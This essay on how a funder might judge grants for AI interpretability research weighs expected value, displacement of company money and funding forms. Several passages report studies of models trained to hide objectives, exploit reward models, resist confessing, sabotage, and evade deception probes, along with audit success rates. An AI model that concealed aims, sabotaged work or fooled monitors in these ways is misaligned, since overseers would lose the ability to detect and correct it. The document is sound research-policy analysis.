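Goodfire has responded by changing how the signal enters training. Its hallucination work uses a frozen copy of Gemma, whose activations depend only on the text it processes, so the model being trained can't improve its score by changing its own activations alone. That model could still learn to write false statements that the probes misjudge.

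In February 2026, Goodfire's Tom McGrath proposed a different approach in *Intentionally Designing the Future of AI*. Developers would divide what a model learns from each training example into meaningful parts and apply only the parts they want. If an answer would teach a chatbot both to give correct medical advice and to flatter the user, the developer would keep the first lesson and discard the second. This approach doesn't directly reward the model for fooling a detector. Chowdhry reports that a critic on LessWrong replied that the pressure would move to parts of the model that nobody knows about or fully understands.

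Nanda has defended the research, though he says he doesn't know how well it will work or how much it will damage interpretability tools. He thinks experiments are a better way to find out than a general ban. That seems reasonable for research on small models, but it is a weaker argument for using the technique on a frontier model, where a mistake could remove a safeguard that people rely on.

How much this matters depends on how hard alignment is. If training produces no tendency to deceive, fewer hallucinations are worth a slightly worse deception probe. If deceptive models are a real possibility, the probe may be one of the few ways to catch them. Goodfire's results on hallucinations don't show which is the case, because Gemma makes false statements without any apparent plan to hide them.

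A company that trains on internal signals gets a better product immediately, but if this makes interpretability tools less reliable, much of the harm falls later on auditors, other labs and the public. A developer could limit the damage by keeping some detectors out of training and using them only as a check. Researchers could test whether this works by training a model against one probe, then building a new probe from fresh examples and checking whether it still detects the behaviour. If it does, the training hasn't hidden the behaviour very well. If it doesn't, they would need behavioural tests to learn whether the behaviour is gone or only harder to detect. A company selling this kind of training has a stake in the result, so outsiders would have good reason to want someone else to run the experiment.

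## Estimate what one more grant adds if alignment is easy or hard

To compare grants, a funder needs an estimate that accounts for how useful the work would be, how likely others are to do it, and how hard alignment might be. Finding work that companies leave out isn't enough, because the work might fail or the money might do more good elsewhere.

*expected value of the grant = Σ [p × V × (1 − D)] − H*

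The symbol Σ means the funder calculates the part in brackets for each possible world and adds the results. The example below uses two worlds, one where alignment is easy and one where it is hard, though a funder could use more.

Each world has a probability *p*, and the probabilities must add up to 1. To estimate *p*, a funder could spread 100 points across Martin's ten levels of difficulty and add up the points for each world. A funder who puts many points on levels 4 and 5, which lie between the easy and hard worlds, should treat them as a third world.

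*V* is how much good the work would do in that world, per unit of money, if nobody else did it. For the hard world, we can estimate this in steps. Suppose preventing the release of a dangerous model is worth 1,000 units, and a project has a 20 percent chance of producing a working tool. If it does, the tool has a 25 percent chance of catching a danger that cheaper methods miss. The lab has a 20 percent chance of using the tool in time and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of acting on the result.

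*V = 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5*

If the tool has only a 2.5 percent chance of catching something that cheaper methods miss, *V* falls to 0.5. *V* is also an average over the whole hard world, including cases where alignment is so hard that no inspection tool would help. If those cases make up half of the hard world, the work has to be worth 10 in the other half for *V* to be 5.

A funder can estimate displacement, *D*, by multiplying the chance that someone else would do the work, the chance that they would then finish in time, and the chance that the people who need the result could use it. If these are 80, 67 and 75 percent, *D* is about 0.4.

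*H* is the harm from speeding up AI capabilities, measured in the same units as *V*.

### Comparing two grants

Suppose a funder is choosing between an interpretability project and research on how governments could verify an agreement to limit AI training. The verification research has no commercial sponsor. The numbers are illustrative and leave out *H* for now.

| Grant | Easy world (probability 0.6) | Hard world (probability 0.4) | Total |
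|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.6 × 1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.12 | 0.4 × 5 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.20 | 1.32 |
| Verification | 0.6 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.27 | 0.4 × 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72 | 0.99 |

If the funder knew that alignment was easy, the interpretability grant would be worth 0.2 per unit of money and the verification grant 0.45, so on these numbers the argument against further interpretability grants would be right. But about nine-tenths of the interpretability grant's total value comes from the case where alignment is hard, so the funder should still prefer that grant unless other assumptions change.

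| Changed assumption | Interpretability | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.99 |
| Companies do all the useful easy-world interpretability work | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Displacement of interpretability in the hard world is 0.7, not 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Interpretability is worth 0.5 in the hard world, not 5 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| The hard world has a probability of 0.1, not 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

Even if startups raised enough money to cover everything needed when alignment is easy, the interpretability grant would still be the better choice. Their funding could change that only if it went to work that matters when alignment is hard. The grants tie when displacement in the hard case reaches about 0.57. The example uses 0.4 because companies have less reason to look for failures that stay hidden, but recent work at OpenAI and Anthropic on misbehaving models is a reason to use a higher figure.

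The grants also tie if the probability of the hard world falls to about 17 percent, or if interpretability's value in that world falls from 5 to about 3.6. That value is the least certain number in the example, because one disputed step could make it ten times smaller. So a funder will usually learn more from evidence on whether interpretability can detect hidden misalignment than from news of another funding round.

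### Whether the tools find hidden aims

The best-known test is an auditing game that Anthropic researchers ran in 2025, described by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The researchers trained a version of Claude to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to keep this aim secret. The aim produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Four teams that didn't know the aim then investigated the model, and three found it.

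Those three teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability, because the losing team lacked the training data too, and the winners used behavioural tests and data searches alongside sparse autoencoders.

AI auditors have since replayed the game many times, which human teams can't do once they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an AI agent with a full set of tools found the hidden aim 13 percent of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its early guesses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 percent. Interpretability and a search tool for the training data were important to success. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

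A real audit may be much harder than finding the bad training data, because that data might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore tested a new tool on the same game without using the training data. The tool uses two modified copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, in the hope that the description will then contain what the activation represents.

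Auditors found the aim 12 to 15 percent of the time with this tool and less than 3 percent of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and treats the result cautiously, but has used the tool to audit two commercial models before release. The descriptions indicated that Claude recognised a test 26 percent of the time on a set of coding problems, compared with less than 1 percent in real conversations. That difference would be surprising if the descriptions were pure invention, although coding problems and conversations also differ in other ways.

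Some of the descriptions still mention details that aren't in the text, and false claims about a model's reasoning are harder to catch. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers started one of these tools on implausible descriptions. After training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal version, but 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. So an accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. The tool also takes a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads.

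A wider test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It uses 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. An AI investigator questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was correct in 35.5 percent of runs with conversation alone, and in 58 percent with the best tool. That tool was a black-box method in which another model writes varied passages for the tested model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

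White-box tools helped only on the easiest targets.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Average effect of white-box tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Weaker | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Almost none |
| Documents describing it | Stronger | Down 3.5 percentage points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 percentage points |

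This pattern counts against the value of interpretability if alignment is hard, because the interpretability tools stopped helping as the models got better at concealment. On the models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool, black-box or otherwise, improved on plain questioning by more than 2.1 points.

These results may be partly due to the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model that often failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence. When a model cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder picked out features for the format of competition problems, but the investigator asked generic coding questions instead of checking for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues also acknowledge that the behaviours were artificial and may be easier to detect than natural ones.

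Audits work better when a model isn't hiding anything. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a human auditor and an AI agent five models to examine. The auditors caught all three that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the harmless ones. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage, so the result is reassuring about obvious misalignment but is weak evidence about how audits would perform if alignment is hard.

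The new tool for describing activations raised the auditors' success rate by roughly ten percentage points. If a grant-funded tool likewise had a 10 percent chance of catching something that cheaper methods miss, *V* in the earlier calculation would be 2 instead of 5. The interpretability grant's total would fall to 0.60, well below the verification grant's 0.99. Higher stakes wouldn't change this ranking, because they would raise the value of preventing a disaster through either grant.

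To justify a value of 5, then, the funder has to expect better tools than researchers have tested so far. That isn't unreasonable, since the describing tool didn't exist when the human teams first played the game. On one set of AuditBench models, which were sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by questioning alone and in 14 of 16 with a tool that answers questions about activations. But black-box methods did at least as well on those models, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs.

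### Arguments against relying on interpretability

Many people support interpretability because a deceptive AI could easily fake good answers but would struggle to fake its own internal computation. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, says he used to believe this made interpretability the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks the argument holds black-box methods to a much stricter standard than interpretability, whose tools also make errors and miss things.

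The hardest task is to show that a model contains no deception, because researchers who find none may have looked in the wrong place. One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest. Another replied that existing explanations capture perhaps 20 to 50 percent of the tiny parts of models they cover.

Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and expects no current method to achieve that against superintelligence. A grant can be worthwhile even if the method it funds falls well short of that standard. Suppose black-box checks catch 60 percent of dangerous models and an internal check catches 20 percent. Together they catch 68 percent if they fail independently (1 − 0.4 × 0.8), but the internal check adds nothing if it catches only models that the black-box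 checks already catch.

This is why Nanda still wants interpretability as one of several imperfect defences, especially for powerful systems that fall short of superintelligence. It wouldn't be his first choice, because he thought reading a model's written reasoning was probably easier. That alternative has become less dependable, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. If they do, interpretability will have more chances to catch what other methods miss, so it will be worth more if alignment is hard, even if the tools don't improve.

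Finding deception in a model may not be enough to stop its release. A commenter on Nanda's post who works on controlling untrustworthy AI doubted that evidence from a model's internals would convince other people. If that doubt is justified, the chance that a lab acts on a finding is lower than the 50 percent used to calculate *V*. A funder could first ask a lab what evidence would make it delay a launch, then pay for a tool to produce that evidence.

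In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) argues more broadly that almost anything people want from interpretability is easier to get without it. If Google DeepMind announced that it had caught a language model deceiving people, he would expect researchers to have found the deception mostly by prompting the model.

Segerie also doubts that deception has to be visible inside a model before it happens. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, who compares a deceptive model to a cleaning robot that has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. A model might similarly have no plan for seizing power until it gets the opportunity, so an auditor who examined it earlier would find no such plan. An auditor also cannot simply list a model's features and remove the dangerous ones. A feature for guns might help a model recognise a weapon in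 a photograph, and dangerous behaviour could come from many features that each look harmless.

The jungle argument is a serious objection to a single inspection before release. It is weaker against monitoring the model while it works, because the plan has to appear somewhere once the opportunity arises. Hubinger replied that detecting or discouraging deception without interpretability looked even harder to him than doing so with it.

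Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Segerie's post that nobody can predict the uses of a scientific breakthrough. He gave the example of electricity, whose applications people would have struggled to list before they understood it. Segerie answered that this argument would support almost any research. Both points seem right, so unforeseen benefits should add something to *V* without making it unlimited. The verification project could have unforeseen benefits too.

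Segerie later said that some of his claims had become incorrect and that interpretability looked more feasible than he had thought, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods that work with directions in a model's activations. He stood by his view of the field's priorities. Sparse autoencoders have since had disappointing results in several tests, so part of his original scepticism may have been more accurate than his correction. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to his critique, points out that such a critique has to show that interpretability fails to improve safety in the vast majority of possible worlds. But even work that helps in a minority of worlds has to beat other uses of the money to be worth funding.

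If alignment is hard, interpretability could also have negative value, because an audit that finds nothing might persuade a lab to release a dangerous model it would otherwise have held back. Segerie worries about this false sense of control. High scores on interpretability metrics can add to it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that common measures of sparse autoencoder quality were often similar for trained language models and for networks with random weights, so an explanation can score well without revealing anything the model learned in training.

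### Whether grants replace company money

*Is public R&D a complement or substitute for private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 2000) reviews 35 years of statistical studies on whether public money for research replaces private spending or attracts more of it. About a third found that public money replaced private money overall. Nearly half of the studies of individual companies found this, compared with about one in seven studies of whole industries or countries.

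The difference may arise because public research can help companies other than the one that receives the money. A less encouraging possibility is that public money bids up researchers' pay, so private research budgets grow without buying more research. David, Hall and Toole also criticised many of the studies for not making clear what would have happened without the public money, a problem that a funder estimating displacement also faces.

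Cause and effect are hard to separate because governments may support industries where companies already plan to spend more. To address this, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used changes in defence research budgets, which often follow wars and political events rather than an industry's prospects. They studied industries across rich countries and companies in France. When government-funded research rose by 10 percent, privately funded research rose by around 5 percent.

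This result is a good reason not to assume that every grant dollar replaces a company's dollar. In principle, displacement can even be negative. An open test that exposes a weakness in labs' tools might lead them to hire more people to fix it, so the grant would add more work than it paid for.

But a grant can displace a lab's spending on a project without reducing its total research spending. Suppose a lab was about to build a deception probe for $1 million, and a government pays for it instead. If the lab uses the freed money to build a faster chatbot, its total research spending stays the same, so the statistics show no displacement, even though the government has paid for a probe that would have existed anyway.

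Defence research funding could also attract more private money than a philanthropic grant. Defence ministries spend on a large scale and may later buy what a company develops, which gives the company a reason to invest alongside them. A modest grant to a university group comes with no such customer. But the group may have little access to commercial funding, so the grant is also less likely to replace private money.

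A grant may also add less research than its budget suggests because researchers are scarce. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that much of the increase in US government research spending went into higher pay. He estimated that ignoring this could make research policy look 30 to 50 percent more effective than it is. A grant also adds less if it hires an experienced interpretability researcher away from another safety project. Newcomers may be easier to find. Segerie reported in 2023 that 14 of the 16 final projects on one AI safety training course were about interpretability, though an organiser of the course replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering skills and weren't a guide to what participants would do later.

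The economic studies can't provide a value for *D*, but they suggest that 0 and 1 are both poor defaults for a grant to an independent group. A moderate error in *D* may not change which grant has the higher total. With the hard-world value still at 5, changing hard-world displacement from 0.4 to 0.3 or 0.5 gives the interpretability grant a total of 1.52 or 1.12, both above the verification grant's 0.99.

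### Work that a grant only brings forward

A grant that only produces a result earlier than a company would still has value if someone needs the result in the meantime. Suppose a grant would produce a tool at the start of 2028 and a company would produce an equivalent one at the start of 2031. If alignment is hard, the earlier tool matters because it could inform one decision between those dates about whether to release a dangerous model.

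If that decision is equally likely to come at any time from 2028 to 2037, it has a 30 percent chance of falling in the three years when only the grant-funded tool exists. Displacement is therefore 0.7, and the interpretability grant's total is 0.72, which is lower than the verification grant's. If the funder puts a 60 percent chance on the decision coming before 2031, displacement falls to 0.4 and the total returns to 1.32. People who expect dangerous AI soon should therefore place more value on bringing work forward, provided the project can finish before the decision.

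A tool that arrives early may also let others start their own work sooner. The funder can count that in the grant's value, but should apply displacement to it too. If alignment is easy, the gain is usually just three extra years of using a helpful tool.

AI could shorten the gap. Nanda thinks it reasonably likely that large numbers of AI systems will do the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability research before superintelligence arrives. These systems might quickly repeat much of the work a grant pays for today. Displacement would then be high for results that nobody needs before then, but lower for work that helps people decide whether to trust the systems, because people need that work before they rely on them.

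### The cost of speeding up AI

Understanding how models work can also help people build more capable ones. Segerie's main example is the induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared, an induction head helps the model predict "Potter" after the next "Harry". Interpretability researchers identified the mechanism, and Segerie says understanding it led to better model architectures.

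Some evidence supports this. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used a test based on induction heads to find out why an alternative to the usual language model design performed worse, then built a new layer that could pass the test. Hyena, a later design that also drew on tests inspired by interpretability, matched the usual design's quality with 20 percent less training computation on texts of about 2,000 tokens.

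It is less clear how much credit interpretability deserves. The tests measure whether a model can copy and recall, which doesn't require knowing how the mechanism works. Elsewhere in his critique, Segerie himself argues that behavioural tests, not interpretability, revealed how suddenly models acquire this copying ability. He also mentions a method for making models run faster that resembles an interpretability technique for reading a model's provisional predictions from its middle layers. But he notes that the paper describing the method doesn't cite the technique, so its inventors may have had the idea independently.

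A funder can estimate the harm in the same way as the benefit. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a project's results speed up AI progress by a month. Losing that month of preparation does 20 units of harm in the hard world and none in the easy world. Displacement reduces the harm too, because the grant adds none if someone else would have made the same discovery in time to have the same effect.

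*H = 0.01 × 0.4 × 20 × (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.05*

That reduces the interpretability grant's total from 1.32 to 1.27. A chance of about 7 percent of speeding up AI by a month would erase its lead over the verification grant. That chance seems high for most single projects, though the harm from a lost month is a guess. With a hard-world value of 4, the lead is only 0.09, and a chance of about 2 percent would erase it.

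The risk depends on the project and on whether its results are published. Research into how models learn efficiently is more likely than a test of deception probes to help someone train a stronger model. Segerie cites Nate Soares, who works on AI risk and has urged interpretability researchers to keep private any results that could significantly advance AI capabilities. But outside auditors can't use a method they don't know about, so secrecy can lower both *H* and *V*. Publishing a test of deception probes will usually be worth the risk, because the test's value comes mostly from letting everyone see which probes fail.

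## Choose a form of funding and check the result

A grant can replace another philanthropist's money as well as a company's. This risk has risen since 2024, because safety-motivated funding has grown several times over. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026).

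### Safety money already in the field

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of public figures and best guesses, covers eleven funders. Its estimates add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice because some funders give through others. Most of this money pays for things other than interpretability.

Coefficient Giving published its main recent call for technical safety proposals in 2025, under its old name, Open Philanthropy. The guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), lists applied white-box work among the funder's favourite topics. The funder thinks that partial understanding of a model can already reduce risk, and that applying methods to practical problems is a good way to improve them. Applicants have to compare their methods with the strongest black-box alternatives. The guide sets a high bar for work on models designed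 to be transparent, which the funder says have had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to [their] tractability". Guide Labs found private investors for that approach.

In 2026, Schmidt Sciences ran a pilot programme devoted to interpretability. It sought methods to detect and reduce deception in language models, because people often can't check whether an answer is true and no existing detector works in every setting. The methods had to outperform ones that don't use a model's weights, and good results could lead to a much larger investment. But the programme's definition of deception includes misleading confidence and excessive agreeableness, which companies already have commercial reasons to fix. Grants for work on those faults are more likely to replace money companies would have spent anyway than grants for work on models that tamper with evidence.

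The UK's Alignment Project covers alignment, control and interpretability, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the funded projects, on trustworthy reasoning, economic incentives and more predictable training. None is mainly about reverse-engineering existing models. The institute planned a second round for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely that year.

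In the United States, the National Science Foundation gave $9 million to launch the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared computing service for studying large models, according to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*. Transformer reports that the White House called for alignment funding a week before the British launch, though calling for funding does not commit any money.

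The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, is a newer source of money. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba accepts that AI companies already spend a lot on model safety but argues that society also needs independent institutions to evaluate models. The four areas of the foundation's AI resilience programme are model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

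| Programme | Date | Amount | How much is interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's technical safety call | Applications until April 2025 | About $40 million over five months | Six or seven of 21 research areas |
| Schmidt Sciences' interpretability pilot | Applications until 26 May 2026 | $300,000 to $1 million per project | All of it |
| Schmidt Sciences' Science of Trustworthy AI | Applications until 17 May 2026 | Up to $5 million per project | Unknown |
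| UK Alignment Project | Launched July 2025, first awards February 2026 | £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | Unknown |
| National Science Foundation grant for NDIF | 2024 | $9 million | All of it |
| OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme | 2026 | More than $130 million in grants being finalised | Unknown, within one of four areas |

Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a job listing on the site of MATS, a research training programme. If between a tenth and a third of that went to interpretability, the total was roughly $15 million to $50 million. The upper figure assumes that interpretability's share of the money matched its share of the research areas in the 2025 call, which is only a guess. The middle of the range is about the same as the $32 million a year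 that interpretability startups might spend on research, so philanthropy may already pay for as much of this work as investors do.

Coefficient Giving may still not fund every good project that another funder passed over. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that person, the money would usually go unspent for another year. The post is meant to attract applicants, but Coefficient Giving also describes staff time as its main constraint. A smaller funder can therefore help by investigating projects that Coefficient Giving has no time to assess, even if it could easily afford to fund them.

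### Academic grants

Academic grants suit slow research with public results, which companies have little reason to fund. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Large Language Model Interpretability Research* (2024) records $1,095,017 over two years for David Bau's research. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research* lists an April 2025 grant of $743,500 for work led by Christopher Potts.

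The subject of a grant still matters. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) reports that one Alignment Project grant supports five full-time researchers for two years to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also work on this problem. An academic team would add more by comparing models from several companies, or by publishing weaknesses that a company would prefer to keep private.

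Academic grants often fail unnoticed, by producing a method that no one outside the field uses. Funders can make this less likely by requiring a comparison with black-box methods. Welcoming negative results, as Schmidt Sciences does, also helps.

### Open tools and shared computing

NDIF is a useful case for asking who would have paid otherwise. In early 2025, a funder might reasonably have concluded that Goodfire's Ember was meeting part of the need NDIF serves, but Goodfire later deprecated the public interface. Displacement is high only if a company keeps a service available for as long as researchers need it.

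Some companies give away computing. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Matching the money for NDIF would take 180 grants of that size. Most likely, without the public grant, some academics would have rented computers themselves, some would have found a company to sponsor them, and many would have studied smaller models. The grant probably displaced some company funding, but not much.

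A shared service can still fail if researchers find it unreliable or if its models fall far behind the frontier. It also can't provide access to a closed model's internals without the owner's permission. Before renewing a grant, the funder could ask how many experiments used models too large for the researchers' own computers. If most could have run on a university machine, the service is mainly saving researchers some effort.

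### Independent auditors

Auditors add the most when they publish findings that a lab would rather not publish. They fail if the lab limits what they can see or say, or if needing future access makes them reluctant to criticise it.

Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI for its six-week assessment, and it had several possible alternatives to philanthropic money. OpenAI could easily afford the salaries, but paying them would weaken Transluce's independence. The OpenAI Foundation wants to support independent evaluators, though its stake in OpenAI creates a similar conflict. Another possible source was the AI Safety Fund, which the labs helped set up with philanthropic partners in 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund at over $10 million, spread across many projects, so it could have paid for a short pilot more easily than for a permanent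 staff of auditors.

A grant to Transluce therefore seems unlikely to replace much company money, but it could easily replace another philanthropist's. A donor could check by asking what Transluce would drop without the grant. If it would drop nothing, the grant frees up money for Transluce's next priority, and the donor should judge that project instead.

The donor should also ask how much of the extra work would involve interpretability. The current pilot reviews OpenAI's tests of behaviour, although Transluce can use some of its own tools on the available models. Transluce has promised to report which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined. That report would help the donor decide whether to pay for more auditors or first support efforts to secure access.

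### Prizes

A prize pays only for success, so it suits problems where judges can recognise the right answer. The organisers could train several models to hide different aims, then pay the first team to identify most of those aims without wrongly flagging harmless models. Startups, academics and labs could all enter. If the winners had to publish their methods and the organisers published every entrant's score, the prize would add work that companies would not otherwise fund.

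Prizes can also reward work that already exists. A lab with a good private detector could enter it and win, and the funder would have paid for publication but no new research. Publication may be worth paying for, but probably at a lower price. Researchers without savings or an employer may be unable to enter, because they have to do the work before anyone pays them. Small advance grants for promising entrants would help.

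Choosing the test is harder. One benchmark uses networks built to follow a known algorithm, with each part of the algorithm in a separate component. Open Philanthropy's guide points out that this benchmark therefore doesn't reward methods for separating several computations within one component, which real models may require. A large prize for that benchmark would draw researchers towards an easier problem. Organisers can reduce this risk by having several teams build the test models and keeping some of the models secret until the final judging.

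### Fellowships and researchers who leave for labs

Labs already pay for some training. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) says Anthropic's fellows programme provides money, mentoring and computing for independent work on subjects including interpretability, and that participants typically make their research public. A philanthropist who copied this programme for the same applicants would probably displace a lot of company money. Open Philanthropy says in *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* that it has also backed a number of training programmes in technical alignment, and suggests that subjects such as information security may be more neglected.

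A fellowship adds more if it finds people whom labs overlook, such as capable scientists in countries without an AI industry, or trains people for auditing jobs that labs don't offer. Its success rate can overstate its effect. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, a summary whose figures need checking, reports that 78 percent of people who completed the MATS programme work in alignment and that Anthropic hired more than 40 percent of its own fellows full-time. Many people in both groups wanted such jobs before they applied. Suppose a programme spends $1 million on ten people and seven become safety researchers. If four would have done so anyway, the programme added three, at about $333,000 each.

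Funders often worry that these researchers will then leave for labs, which can pay much more. One early example suggests this can turn out well. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) records $116,072 for a postdoctoral position for Sam Marks, who later moved to Anthropic and led its auditing game on hidden aims. A university group would have struggled to run that experiment because it required Anthropic's model and training systems.

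People inside a lab can also persuade colleagues to use a method, and they may notice a danger before outsiders do. Even if the lab would have filled the job anyway, the person it would have hired may now work for an auditor or a university, so the field can gain a researcher without the lab's team growing.

The benefit is smaller if the researcher ends up improving products or can't publish. Universities and auditors also lose experienced people who could have trained others. A funder can't reasonably forbid someone from changing jobs, but it can require public results during the fellowship and pay enough that staying outside a lab is realistic. Coefficient Giving is now encouraging grantees to offer higher salaries for this reason. It also wants lab staff to leave and start their own projects, so some people may move in the other direction.

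### Buying shares in a startup

Safety funders can invest as well as give. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* says its affiliated organisations make both grants and investments. The Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic, which *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts will donate $100 million in 2026, also makes for-profit investments. The Alignment Project's recipients may also receive venture capital from private backers.

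An investment can return money for later grants, so its charitable cost is less than the amount invested:

*charitable cost = money invested − present value of the expected return*

If a funder invests $1 million in a startup and expects to get back $600,000 in today's money, the charitable cost is $400,000, so the funder should compare the investment with a $400,000 grant. If the funder expects a full commercial return, the charitable cost is zero, but ordinary investors would probably have bought the same shares.

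The main way equity fails to add anything is by replacing money that another investor would have provided. A $1 million investment in Goodfire's $150 million round would almost certainly have done this. Equity adds more at the beginning, when a team wants to sell deception tests to auditors and commercial investors think the market is too small. It can also add something if the funder gets terms that other investors wouldn't ask for, such as a promise to publish failed tests or keep an open version of the tool available. Such promises should be written into a contract, because a small shareholder may be unable to enforce them after the company is sold.

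Owning shares also creates a conflict of interest. A funder that profits when a startup sells more detectors may be slow to pay for a study that might show they don't work. The funder could give decisions about such studies to people with no stake in the company.

Future donations already depend heavily on the value of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. If valuations fell, a safety funder that also invests in AI startups would see both the donations it receives and its investments shrink. One advantage is that the funder would probably have the most money when AI is advancing fastest and safety work is most needed, because valuations are likely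 to be highest then. But an auditor has to pay salaries even when valuations are low, so a grant that guarantees several years of funding would protect it better than an investment in its shares.

### What to ask an applicant

A funder can learn most of what it needs to estimate displacement by asking the applicant four questions and checking the answers with other people.

1. Could a startup or lab fund this? The applicant should name the companies they approached and explain why each refused. "They liked it but wanted to keep the results private" is a much better reason for a grant than "we didn't ask." In one research area, Open Philanthropy asked for proposals that go further than commercial researchers already have incentives to go, and other funders could apply that test more widely. They should also ask which philanthropists have seen the proposal.

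2. Will the results be public? The answer should cover code, data and failed experiments as well as the final paper. If a company can review the work first, the funder needs to know what it can remove and how long it can delay publication. A tool for auditors may be useful with a few sensitive details removed, but a test of competing products loses much of its value if a seller can withhold its own score.

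3. Who gets access to which models? A letter saying that a lab is interested isn't permission to read a model's activations. The applicant should say whether they need the finished model or earlier versions from training, who has agreed to provide them, and what the team will do if the lab changes its mind. A project that can continue on open models is safer to fund.

4. What result would end the project? For a deception detector, the team might agree to stop if, after a year, adding it to the best black-box method catches fewer than five extra deceptive models in every hundred, with no increase in false accusations. The test should use the two methods together because, as Open Philanthropy's guide notes, a probe that does worse on its own can still improve the combination. Without a threshold set in advance, a team can nearly always find a reason to continue.

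These answers also help the funder choose a form of funding. If a company would fund the work but keep it private, the funder could offer a smaller payment for publication. If the team has no access to a suitable model, hiring more researchers won't help much. Small projects don't need a long investigation, though, because spending $20,000 of staff time to improve a decision about a $50,000 grant is usually a poor use of money.

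### What to check after one and two years

The funder should write down its estimate of displacement before making the grant. Otherwise it could easily decide afterwards that any useful result would never have existed without the money. It should also record who else was working on the problem and when they expected to finish.

| When | Signs that the grant displaced company money | Signs that it filled a gap |
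|---|---|---|
| After one year | A company releases an equivalent that it had planned before the grant; a partner lab moves its own budget for the project elsewhere | Similar teams without grants have stopped; the team has published something a company had reason to keep private |
| After two years | Several companies offer the same thing on terms that auditors and academics can use | Outsiders still depend on the work; a lab has changed a test or delayed a release because of it |

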